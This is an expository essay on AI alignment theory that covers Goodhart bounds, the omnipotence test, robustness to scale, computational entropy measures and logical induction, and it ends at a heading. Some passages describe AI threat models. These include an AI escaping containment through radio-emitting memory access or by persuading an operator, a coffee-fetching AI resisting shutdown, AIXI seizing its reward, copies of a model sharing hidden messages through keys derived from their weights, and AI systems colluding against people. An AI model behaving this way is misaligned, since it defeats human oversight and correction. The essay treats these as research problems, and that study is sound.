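A reader of Wentworth's essay objected that no real device has zero mutual information with its secrets. Any physical influence creates some dependence, and other influences will almost never cancel it exactly. Nobody could confirm by measurement that the mutual information was zero, either. If two people each flip a fair coin three times and both get heads, heads, tails, the mutual information estimated from those flips is about 0.92 bits, even though the coins are independent.

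Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. Let u be the true value of each option and u′ the proxy, and suppose that they differ by at most ε on every option. Let x* be the best option by the true measure and x′ the best by the proxy. Then

u(x′) ≥ u′(x′) − ε ≥ u′(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle one holds because x′ has the highest proxy score. So an optimizer that maximizes the proxy loses at most 2ε of true value, however powerful it is.

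A bound on the proxy's error has to hold on every option, because a strong optimizer can find a single exception. Suppose there are a million options with true values from 0 to 100, and the proxy is within 1 of the truth on all but one of them. The exception is worth 0, but its proxy score is 200. The average error is at most about 1, and someone who checks a thousand options at random has one chance in a thousand of finding the exception. An optimizer that compares all million options will choose it and get a true value of 0, while one that looks at only a few will probably miss it. Goodhart failures in practice are similar. The proxy is accurate in the region where people tested it, and optimization moves the system out of that region.

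For the radio, a small leak does give a useful guarantee. If the signal carries at most δ bits about a secret bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then even an unlimited adversary has an advantage of at most √(2 ln 2 · δ), or about 1.18√δ. A leak of one millionth of a bit allows an advantage of at most about 0.0012. The engineers have to count the total leakage over the device's life. If it sends the same secret a million times with fresh noise, the leaks can add up to a full bit, and the bound no longer limits the adversary's advantage.

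The objector replied that a finite sample can't give even an approximate value for the mutual information that is reliable for every possible device. Wentworth answered that engineers don't have to measure an arbitrary device. They can choose a design whose leak they can bound, for instance by surrounding it with enough lead, just as programmers write software that avoids infinite loops even though no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. The objector responded that programmers can read their own code, while engineers know the laws of physics only from observation.

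I(S; X) = 0 is therefore a good target, but a proof of it covers only the engineers' model of the device, which may omit a channel such as vibration or a magnetic coupling between two components. The true name does protect the engineers from underestimating what an adversary can do with a channel they know about.

A zero-mutual-information condition also has to cover everything the adversary sees. Suppose the device's electricity use reveals a random bit P, and its radio signal is R = K ⊕ P, where K is a bit of the secret key. P acts as a one-time pad, so R and P each have zero mutual information with K, but anyone who observes both can compute R ⊕ P = K. The right condition is zero mutual information between K and the pair (R, P). Even a true name gives the wrong answer if somebody applies it to an incomplete list of observations.

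The objector's main complaint was that the adversary listening to the radio is hostile from the start, so the example resembles an attempt to contain an AI that is already against its makers. If alignment means containing such an AI, any tiny flaw could be fatal. Another researcher replied that the plan is to build systems that are on our side and use their abilities to keep things going as intended, so nobody would be searching for every flaw. He also conceded that Wentworth hadn't really argued that guessing true names would achieve this.

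### The omnipotence test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, proposed a test for whether an AI is on our side. If the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose, running its code should not lead to disaster. Yudkowsky would treat failure as a bug in the design, however unlikely the AI is ever to have such power. The AI could pass without using the power well, for example by noticing that something strange has happened and suspending itself until its operators have investigated.

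The test is needed because people are bad at judging what an advanced AI can't do. A design that fails it relies on a guess that the AI won't discover a certain fact, won't think of a certain strategy, or won't become more capable faster than a programmer can press the pause button. Yudkowsky thinks the case for safety shouldn't rest on such guesses when the AI may be smarter than the people making them. Conjecture, an alignment company, made a related point in 2022 by comparing safeguards to the buttresses of a cathedral. A buttress is designed for some range of forces, but nobody knows what range an alignment safeguard would have to withstand.

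Yudkowsky compares an alignment concept that fails under unlimited optimization to a space probe whose software would crash if four planets lined up. NASA engineers would fix the fault even if the planets weren't due to line up for a century, because the crash shows that the code handles some general case wrongly. For an AI that relies on a programmer to pause it, the corresponding fix might be a design in which the AI detects its own new abilities and waits for approval before using them. Similarly, an AI that carries out only the kinds of plans its users have approved is safer than one that avoids a list of forbidden plans, because a sudden increase in power creates many new plans that nobody thought to forbid.

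Yudkowsky's test sets a different requirement from cryptographic security. A cryptographer assumes that the adversary is searching for an attack and tries to prove that the search will fail. An omniscient adversary would already know the secret key, so even the one-time pad would fail the test, as would every lock and wall. An AI can therefore pass only because of what it tries to do.

*Non-adversarial principle*, a page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky published much of his work on alignment, states the general rule that the operators and the AI should, by design, never come into conflict. It rejects any plan that relies on the AI searching for a way onto the internet and failing to find one, because the AI may consider strategies that its designers never imagined. For example, it might make its memory chips transmit mobile-phone signals by accessing them in the right pattern, or persuade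 an operator to let it out. The designers could block both strategies, but only because somebody has already thought of them. They should instead make sure that the AI doesn't run the search.

Nobody knows how to do this reliably, and Arbital calls the implementation of its own principle a major open problem. If an AI is built to fetch coffee and has a shutdown button, it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off, so a capable search for ways to fetch coffee includes, by default, a search for ways to stay switched on. If the designers simply reward the AI for having a button, it will have an incentive to keep anyone from pressing it. If they give it the goal that the button is pressed whenever people want to press it, it will try to influence what people want. They could add a rule that it should shut down once someone presses the button, but then it might first build another AI to get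 the coffee.

Other researchers doubt that safety requires alignment concepts to hold against unlimited optimization. Human values wouldn't survive every possible manipulation, but people mostly manage because they don't seek out situations that would corrupt them. Chatbots also behave badly in some contexts, but they don't steer conversations towards those contexts, so people who aren't trying to break them rarely see the problem. The usual reply is that a system that searches hard for high-scoring plans, or a training process that searches for high-scoring systems, will find errors in the scoring even without an attacker. The 2ε argument supports this reply for systems that actually maximize a score, but less so for systems that don't.

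Yudkowsky's *Niceness is the first line of defense* allows precautions that rely on estimates of what an AI can do, but only as a fallback. It says designers should first assume that every external restraint will fail and build an AI that would be harmless anyway. They should then assume that they have failed at this and add measures that would prevent a catastrophe as long as the AI has realistic abilities and can't break the laws of physics, such as disconnecting the computers from the internet or putting them in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Nuclear power stations similarly have containment shells, even though no operator plans for the core to melt. Yudkowsky recommends ignoring the fallback measures at first because they distract designers from the harder task of making the AI harmless.

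### Starting with a Jupiter-sized computer

Alignment theory also assumes unlimited computing power for a different purpose, to make problems easier. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No computer could finish that search, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion. But Shannon understood what a chess program had to do, and Poe would have lacked that understanding even with faster machinery.

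In 2015, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explained that MIRI chose its research problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. He gave the example of programming a Jupiter-sized computer that controls factories and laboratories to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. He said nobody knew how to write that program.

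They did know how to write a similar program. If a computer receives pictures and questions about them from a sealed box that scores its answers, the program can treat every possible computer program up to some size as a hypothesis about the box. It discards the hypotheses that don't fit what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the answers with the highest predicted score. The box has to be indestructible, because otherwise the highest-scoring plan may be to break it open and change the score. The mathematician Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that works this way. Because Hutter defined it exactly, critics could show that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal, and nobody could reply that he had meant something else.

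The diamond goal is harder because no box provides a score. The computer has to find the carbon atoms in each hypothesis, and it has to keep the same goal when it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. This conceptual gap remains even with unlimited computing power, so the method separates it from the practical problem of making a program fast.

Wentworth (2020) argues in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* that unlimited computing power can't make a problem harder. Any solution to the original problem still works, since nobody has to use the extra power. If nobody can solve the problem even with unlimited computing power, the difficulty probably comes from something other than computation.

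This is the reverse of the argument from cryptography, which gives the adversary unlimited power and so makes the designer's task harder. A design that succeeds under that assumption will also resist weaker adversaries. Giving the designer unlimited power makes the task easier, so success shows little about real machines and only failure is informative. The two assumptions are easy to confuse in alignment because the AI is both the designer's tool and the possible adversary.

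Even failure with unlimited computation is hard to interpret. One reader of Wentworth's post mentioned the "malign universal prior", the worry that some of the simple programs an agent like AIXI uses for prediction would contain intelligent beings who could manipulate the predictions. Real systems might never have this problem. Wentworth agreed that the failure of one unlimited algorithm doesn't show that a problem is hard, because researchers can use another. To conclude that it is hard, they have to find that every approach they know fails.

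A solution that assumes unlimited computing power can also avoid the question that mattered. For example, an AI with enough computing power could decide whether to trust a successor it has designed by simulating it exactly. But this requires the AI to be bigger than its successor, and the interesting question was how it could trust something at least as capable as itself. Researchers at MIRI therefore added the requirement that the AI must reason about its successor without predicting each action. Nobody can run a program that needs unlimited computing power, so mistakes that a test would have exposed can also go unnoticed.

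In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy lists as the first gap in the AIXI model that it ignores limits on computation. Restricting the hypotheses to programs that run within some time limit usually still gives an agent that is far too slow. Guarantees that assume the truth is among the hypotheses also stop applying, because an agent can usually consider only hypotheses that it has the computing power to simulate, and the real world isn't one of them. Going from an unlimited agent to a limited one can therefore take new mathematics as well as engineering.

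### Robustness to scale

In *Robustness to Scale* (2018), Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at MIRI, suggested the more flexible requirement that a proposal for an AI should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the AI's abilities change. He considers three kinds of change.

- **Scaling up.** The whole system becomes more capable. Designers can check for trouble by imagining that the AI really did maximize whatever it is optimizing. If they rely on restrictions that make a good side effect the easiest route to its goal, a stronger AI may find a way round them.
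- **Scaling down.** The system is weaker than the designers expected. Garrabrant imagines an AI that predicts what people would approve of and acts on the predictions. If the predictions are perfect, it does only what people would accept. If they are slightly wrong and the AI builds predictions on top of predictions, the errors can multiply until it is pursuing a goal that looks random.
- **Relative scale.** One part becomes more capable than another. If one component suggests plans and another looks for faults in them, a much stronger suggester may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

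The omnipotence test covers only the first of these. Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) is by a researcher who had only recently seen why the second matters. In cryptography, security against unlimited adversaries includes security against weaker ones, but an AI design can be safe with unlimited power and dangerous with less, because its safety depends on the AI getting something right, such as what people would approve of.

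Garrabrant worried about any proposal that isn't strongly robust, partly because he expected abilities to increase a great deal and perhaps quickly. But he conceded that robustness is very hard to achieve. People may have to depend on systems that lack it and be careful not to push them too far, and he asked only that they realise they are doing so. Another researcher thought measurement could resolve many of these concerns. Scaling down is less of a concern if tests show that a component is well above the level at which the system would fail. Relative scale may also be manageable where there is good evidence about the two parts. For instance, a model after one more small step of training is unlikely to be much better than the model before it.

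As one reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out, how much robustness is enough depends on how strong oversight must be before a trained model does what its overseers intend, which nobody knows. Almost any method will work if very weak oversight is enough, but only true names will work if no finite amount is enough. Most of the disagreement is about the range in between.

The researcher Wei Dai suggested calling an AI aligned if it would produce good results with infinite computing power. Paul Christiano, who has worked on alignment methods for machine learning systems, objected to putting the unlimited case into the definition. He proposed calling such an AI "asymptotically aligned" and keeping "aligned" for systems that are aligned as implemented in the real world. He found even the asymptotic property difficult to define. His attempt was that an AI with infinite computing power and perfect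 information about its operator makes the best decisions according to the operator's preferences, where "preferences" stood for a concept that nobody had yet defined.

The distinction between bounded and unbounded computation matters because infinite computing power removes difficulties that alignment researchers care about, including an AI's imperfect understanding of people. Christiano discusses an AI that, if it is too weak, secretly plots to kill everyone. With infinite computing power it would never begin the plot, so it could count as asymptotically aligned.

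## Can a system leak information that no efficient observer can use?

Wentworth's condition for a device that doesn't leak is zero mutual information, which rules out leaks to any observer. Most devices that handle secrets violate this condition by design. For example, a phone broadcasts its owner's messages all day, encrypted under short keys.

Suppose a device does the same with its internal state M, which consists of 1,000 uniformly random bits. It draws a random 128-bit key K, stretches it with a pseudorandom generator G, and transmits C = M ⊕ G(K). Anyone who has both C and K can compute M, so an observer who has only C can't be more uncertain about M than about K:

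H(M | C) ≤ H(K) = 128

I(M; C) = H(M) − H(M | C) ≥ 1,000 − 128 = 872 bits.

An unlimited observer can try every key and reduce the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states to a list of at most 2¹²⁸. It can't tell which of these is correct. But if it learns the first 200 bits of M from another source, almost certainly only one candidate fits, and it can read off the other 800 bits. The same 200 bits don't help an efficient observer find the other 800, because it can't predict the rest of G's output from its first 200 bits.

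The reduction for this cipher shows that an efficient observer who learned anything useful from C could also distinguish the output of G from random bits. Zero mutual information is therefore sufficient for secrecy, but secrecy from efficient observers does not require it. Under Shannon's key bound, the device could achieve zero mutual information only with a key as long as everything it transmits. Researchers have proposed several weaker definitions, which differ in what they measure and in whether anyone can check them on a real device.

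### Pseudoentropy

*A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) defines computational entropy, a measure of how random a string looks to efficient observers. A distribution has computational entropy of at least s bits if some efficient procedure produces a distribution that has at least s bits of real entropy and that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from the first one. G(K) has at most 128 bits of real entropy, because applying a function can't increase entropy. Its computational entropy is 1,000 bits, because no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a string with 1,000 bits of real entropy. Cryptographers speak of pseudoentropy when the computational entropy is larger than the real entropy.

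The relevant measure for the leaking device is the pseudoentropy of M given C. Let U be 1,000 fresh random bits. No efficient program can distinguish the pair (C, M) from the pair (C, U), because nearly the same reduction as for the cipher would turn such a program into a distinguisher for G. So M still has all 1,000 bits of pseudoentropy after the broadcast, although only 128 bits of real entropy remain.

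One-way permutations show how pseudoentropy can exceed real entropy by one bit. A one-way permutation f is a one-way function that only reorders the n-bit strings. Pick random n-bit strings x and r, publish f(x) and r, and let b be the parity of the bits of x that r selects. Since f(x) and r determine b, it has no real entropy. But Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that an efficient algorithm for predicting b noticeably better than a coin flip would give an efficient algorithm for reversing f, so b looks random to any efficient observer. Håstad and colleagues found a similar gap in every one-way function and showed how to combine many copies of it into a pseudorandom generator. Vadhan's *Computational Entropy* (2019) surveys simpler constructions that also widen such gaps.

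Other definitions of entropy for efficient observers give different numbers. An observer can guess a key at random and decrypt, which yields the whole of M with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. M therefore has at most 128 bits of entropy left when entropy is measured by the best chance of guessing M. *Fully Quantum Computational Entropies* (2025) makes this point about pseudorandom strings in general. Pseudoentropy is the right measure if learning any fact about the state would do harm, and the guessing measure is right if the danger is that someone obtains the whole state, as with a password.

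Testing can't establish pseudoentropy. Linear congruential generators, an old way of producing random-looking numbers, pass many standard statistical tests, but Håstad and colleagues cite an efficient test that these generators fail. Engineers therefore need a proof that the state still has high pseudoentropy given the signal. Such a proof usually starts from a hardness assumption and covers only the device as they have modelled it.

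### Information for a chosen class of predictors

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, let the user choose the class of observers. Let 𝒱 be a set of predictors. Each one takes a signal x, or a blank input ∅, and outputs a probability for every possible value of a secret Y. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, so a 50% prediction costs 1 bit and a certain, correct one costs nothing. Write f[x](y) for the probability that f gives to y after seeing x. Then

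H_𝒱(Y | X) = inf over f in 𝒱 of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_𝒱(Y | ∅) = inf over f in 𝒱 of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X).

The 𝒱-information I_𝒱 is the number of bits by which the signal improves the class's best prediction. Predictors in the class must be able to ignore the signal, so I_𝒱 is never negative.

If 𝒱 contains every function, 𝒱-information equals mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, 𝒱-information is proportional to R², the share of variance that linear regression explains. R² is zero exactly when the correlation is zero. So the failed proxy (correlation) and the true name (mutual information) in Wentworth's radio example apply the same definition to two different classes of observer.

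Computation can increase 𝒱-information. Let X be two independent fair coin flips, a and b, let Y = a ⊕ b, and let 𝒱 contain only logistic regressions, which base their prediction on a weighted sum of the inputs. Neither flip alone helps predict Y, and no weighted sum of them does better than a 50% prediction, so I_𝒱(X → Y) = 0. Replacing the signal with t(X) = (a ⊕ b, b) raises the 𝒱-information to 1 bit, because a logistic regression can read Y from the first entry.

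Mutual information can't rise like this, because I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for every function t, by the data processing inequality. Here it is 1 bit both times. The inequality holds because an observer of X can always compute t(X) and then apply any predictor f. When predictors are restricted to a class 𝒱, f may be in 𝒱 while "first t, then f" is not. Xu and colleagues give the example of RSA encryption with a known public key. The public key determines the secret one, so decryption adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it turns text that a language-processing model can't use into text that it can. *Data Checklist* (2024) therefore describes such processing as making existing information more usable.

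One objection to *Why Agent Foundations?* was that nobody can confirm zero mutual information by measurement. 𝒱-information is easier to measure if the class of predictors is simple enough. Suppose every predictor in the class gives the true value a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰. With a million samples and 98% confidence, Xu and colleagues' theorem bounds the estimation error by about 0.06 bits plus a term for the complexity of the class. That is enough to rule out a large leak to those predictors. Reducing the 0.06 bits to a millionth of a bit would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ samples.

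The theorem also assumes that the best predictor in the class has been found. In practice, engineers train a neural network and hope it comes close, so a low estimate may only mean that training went badly. A low value also doesn't show that predictors outside the class would do badly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a neural network's representation can contain a lot of information about some quantity in a form that a given class of predictors can barely use. So a researcher who trains a simple classifier on the representation and finds nothing hasn't shown that the information is absent.

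An average can also hide a rare but severe leak. If the device sends its 1,000-bit state unencrypted once in a million broadcasts and marks those broadcasts, the average leak is only 0.001 bits per broadcast, but each marked broadcast reveals the whole state. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a pointwise version of 𝒱-information, which gives a value for each case and can be negative where the signal misleads the predictor. Engineers could look for such leaks among its largest values, but only if they had recorded one of the rare broadcasts.

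Letting 𝒱 contain all efficient programs does not give the cryptographic definition of secrecy if the device uses one fixed key for many broadcasts. One of those programs has the correct 128-bit key written into it and decrypts every broadcast, so the 𝒱-information is high even if nobody could find that program. In a cryptographic security game, the adversary is fixed before the challenger draws the key. To get the same guarantee from 𝒱-information, the engineers have to average over random keys and use one predictor for all of them.

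### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, wanted to measure how much a limited learner can take from a dataset. They start from the shortest description of the data in two parts, a program that assigns probabilities and the bits still needed to specify the data under those probabilities. Among programs P that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises

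|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the second term for P*. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. A string of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while 010101… has little of either.

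For the output of a pseudorandom generator with n output bits and advantage ε, the time-bounded entropy is provably above n − 2 − nε, and the epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. With n = 1,000 and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, the first bound is just under 998 bits. The proof is by reduction to the generator's security. Since probabilities add up to 1, a program can assign a probability of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁾ or more to at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings, so a random string is among them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. If the generator's outputs were among them much more often, the program could be used to distinguish those outputs from random strings, which the generator's security rules out.

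In practice, researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The easier method adds up how far the loss at each training step lay above the final loss. Its result isn't a strict bound and is usually several times larger than that of a more rigorous method, in which one network learns from data that another generates. The two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more epiplexity. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither method can provide a signal for each batch of data with little compute, which makes epiplexity hard to train on directly.

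Some of the experiments used cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change in steps. A rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The networks were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict its state 48 steps later under one of three equally short rules. Under rule 15 they soon predicted it perfectly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was maximal and there was no epiplexity. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high.

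In another experiment, which resembles an attack on a very short key, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting bits from the network. The network eventually reached the best possible loss each time, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as if it had learned to try every combination and discard those that didn't fit. That strategy is feasible for five hidden bits, which have only 32 combinations, but not for 128 hidden bits.

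They also compared natural data at a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, using models of up to 160 million parameters. Epiplexity was a tiny part of the total information in every case. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games. Small images had the most total information but the least epiplexity, since over 99% of their information was random detail such as exact pixel values. The order of the data also affected how much structure the networks absorbed. Networks that saw the final position of a chess game before its moves had a harder task than those that saw the moves first, and they absorbed more. After further training, they did about as well on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging who was ahead. This fits the idea that epiplexity measures something reusable, though Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular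 task.

Epiplexity is a poor test for leaks. If the device broadcast its random state unencrypted, epiplexity would be low despite the leak, because there would be no structure to learn and a very short program could copy the state from the signal. The table compares the measures, in bits, for three signals, assuming a fresh key for each broadcast.

| What the device broadcasts | Mutual information with the state | Pseudoentropy left in the state | 𝒱-information for efficient programs | Epiplexity of the state, given the signal |
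|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated noise | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | Small constant |
| The state, encrypted under a 128-bit key | At least 872 | 1,000 | About 0 | Small constant |
| The state, unencrypted | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | Small constant |

Time-bounded entropy does distinguish the last two rows, because an efficient observer still has about 1,000 bits to learn in one and none in the other.

### Choosing the observer

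Requiring only that no efficient observer can use the leak is a weaker condition than Wentworth's and much easier to satisfy. Its main drawback is that someone has to specify the observers, including how long they compute and what they already know. For an AI system, one possible observer is another copy of the same model. The two copies have the same weights, so they can use any secret the model can derive from its weights as a key. The second copy can then easily read messages that may be useless to everyone else.

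We can infer little about a stronger class of observers from a guarantee for a weaker one. Better predictors can only lower the two entropies in the definition of 𝒱-information, but the difference between them can rise or fall. Suppose the secret is one random bit written twice and the signal is that bit. Observers who have to predict the two copies separately gain 2 bits from the signal. Observers who know that the copies agree gain only 1, because they had only 1 bit of uncertainty before seeing the signal. Epiplexity can also fall as the computing budget grows. In another experiment with rule 54, it rose at first and then dropped abruptly, probably because the larger networks could simulate the simple rule step by step.

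An eavesdropper can also record the broadcast and wait. A stolen key reveals the state whether the device used G or a one-time pad. If the engineers destroy the pad after use, the recording can never reveal the state. But if they destroy a 128-bit key, a faster search or a newly found weakness in G would still reveal every state the device ever sent. The computational guarantee is therefore best suited to secrets that soon lose their value, such as the questions in a test that an AI system will take next week. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a similar effect in learning. A risk model can learn a great deal from a market simulator, but once the simulator's source code is provided, there may be almost no structure left to discover.

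How much X helps an observer predict Y also depends on what else the observer has. If the observer already has Z, the relevant quantity is the improvement from adding X, H_𝒱(Y | Z) − H_𝒱(Y | X, Z). This can be large even if X and Z are each useless alone, as with a ciphertext and its key.

For ordinary entropy, ℓ extra bits of side information reduce the average uncertainty about a secret by at most ℓ bits. *Computational Notions of Quantum Min-Entropy* (2017) describes a similar rule for a relaxed form of pseudoentropy, and notes that it fails if the extra leak is too long. The encrypted device's state, for example, has 1,000 bits of pseudoentropy after the broadcast. If the rule always held, 872 would remain after the 128-bit key leaked, but none do. Leaking ten bits of the key does far less harm, because it only makes key search about a thousand times faster.

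Many small leaks are harder to handle. Skórski (2013), in *Modulus Computational Entropy*, reports a finding by Krenn and colleagues that, under the most common definitions of computational entropy, a new leak of ℓ bits reduces the entropy by only ℓ bits if the guarantee may also weaken exponentially in the total length of all earlier leaks. Skórski proposes a slightly stronger definition under which the loss depends only on the new leak, but engineers who want to use it must show that their device satisfies it.

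## How can beliefs be judged against opponents with limited computing time?

Someone who intercepts a message encrypted under a short key often has all the information needed to read it and lacks only the computing time. People are in the same position with many mathematical questions. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives an example. A car passes with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend offers you odds of 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. You can't factor it in your head, but you know that near N, roughly one number in ln N is prime, which is about 6% here. You can also see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, which multiplies the chance by 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 and brings it to about 22%. The bet is worth taking, since at those odds the chance only has to be above 1/11.

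You would lose, because 7,614,829 = 271 × 28,099. Your estimate of 22% was still sensible against a friend who was also guessing, but it would have lost you a lot of money against a friend with a calculator.

### Why no program can meet the classical standard

In the 1920s and 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed judging beliefs by the bets they lead to. Suppose that if you give a statement probability p, you must buy or sell, for p dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. If your prices for "rain" and "no rain" are both 60 cents, a bookmaker can sell you both tickets for $1.20 and pay back only $1. A set of bets that guarantees you a loss is called a Dutch book. You are safe from Dutch books exactly when your prices obey the rules of probability.

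One of those rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since a true mathematical statement follows from anything. So you must be at least as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. If you are less sure, you will sell a bet on the digit at too low a price, and a bookmaker who has computed the digit can buy it for a certain profit. To be safe from a bookmaker with unlimited computing power, you would have to know every theorem already.

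*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can compute a probability for every sentence of arithmetic while giving probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) and adding correctly over mutually exclusive sentences. If one could, a second program could go through the sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, choosing one that has positive probability together with everything accepted so far. At least one of the two always does, and the program can find it by computing both probabilities more and more accurately until one is clearly above zero. The accepted sentences would form a consistent theory that contains the axioms and settles every question in arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out any program that produces such a theory.

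A program can produce a sequence of estimates that converges to probabilities of this kind. Mercier and colleagues consider such a sequence almost useless, because nobody can tell at any stage how close the estimates are. Logical induction, which researchers at MIRI had proposed ten years earlier, also produces a converging sequence, but with guarantees about the estimates along the way.

### A market that no efficient trader can exploit

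*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner who sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence each day and must buy or sell shares at that price. A slow process also lists theorems. By day n, it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

An efficient trader is a program that outputs its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. The orders can depend on all prices so far, including that day's. Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's shares in every "plausible" world, meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A share is worth $1 in worlds where its sentence is true and nothing in the others. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day,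 has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is listed on day 10, the trader is worst off on day 9, when it has spent $4.50 on shares that are worthless in some plausible worlds. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by 50 cents on each share it has bought. The trader exploits the market because its losses never exceed $4.50 while its gains grow without limit.

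This criterion relaxes the classical standard by limiting the trader's computing time and allowing the trader a finite profit. Limiting time alone wouldn't be enough, because a programmer can write any particular theorem into an efficient trader in advance, just as a short program can contain a secret key. Such a trader can always make some money on its theorem before the price rises. The lower bound on losses excludes traders who win only by doubling their stake after every loss.

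A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose Peano arithmetic can't prove or refute either φ or ψ but does prove "φ or ψ". Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" is listed, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The prices therefore have to be consistent with logical relationships even between sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute.

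Among other things, the criterion implies that every sentence's price converges and that the limiting prices obey all the rules of probability. Prices can also become accurate before proofs are available. Suppose an efficient program writes down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, … whose proofs are so long that φₙ isn't listed until well after day n. The price of φₙ on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could buy these theorems at a discount, wait for the proofs and repeat this forever. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

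*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using such prices for programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. With limited computing time, it either finds the proof or doesn't, and it can't express partial confidence. A logical inductor could put a price on "the opponent will cooperate" while the search is still running. AI systems might also use this kind of transparency to collude against the people they work for.

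### How the algorithm sets its prices

The traders react to the algorithm's prices, which could make suitable prices impossible to find. Consider the sentence χ, "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and traders should buy. Otherwise, χ is false and they should sell. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it trades at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices. Then a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 has some price in between at which it doesn't trade.

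With that requirement in place, the algorithm works as follows on day n.

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient ones. The list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and stops the program when its time is up.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on dollars, scaling down the orders of each copy so that it can't lose more than its budget in any plausible world. It then multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds everything up. The result is one large trader, the "trading firm".
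3. It looks for prices at which the firm's orders would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

Such prices always exist. A rule can raise the price of whatever the firm would buy and lower the price of whatever it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Since the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit in any world. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one that is close enough.

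Across all days, the firm gains less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1. Its losses are also limited, because the budgets multiplied by their weights add up to $2. If some trader k could exploit the market, its copy with a large enough budget b could too, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction, 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, of an unlimited profit. The firm's gain would then exceed $1, so no trader can exploit the market.

The logical induction algorithm does far more computing than any trader it resists. On day n it simulates n traders, and no single polynomial bounds the time limits of all the traders on its list. It also checks each candidate list of prices against every combination of truth values. For 100 sentences there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. In cryptography, by contrast, the honest parties do less computing than the attacker, since encrypting a message takes a moment and an attacker may spend years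 trying to break it.

The method also works with time limits other than polynomial time. An algorithm that considered only traders running in linear time would need less computation, but its prices would reflect fewer patterns.

### Betting on a digit of π

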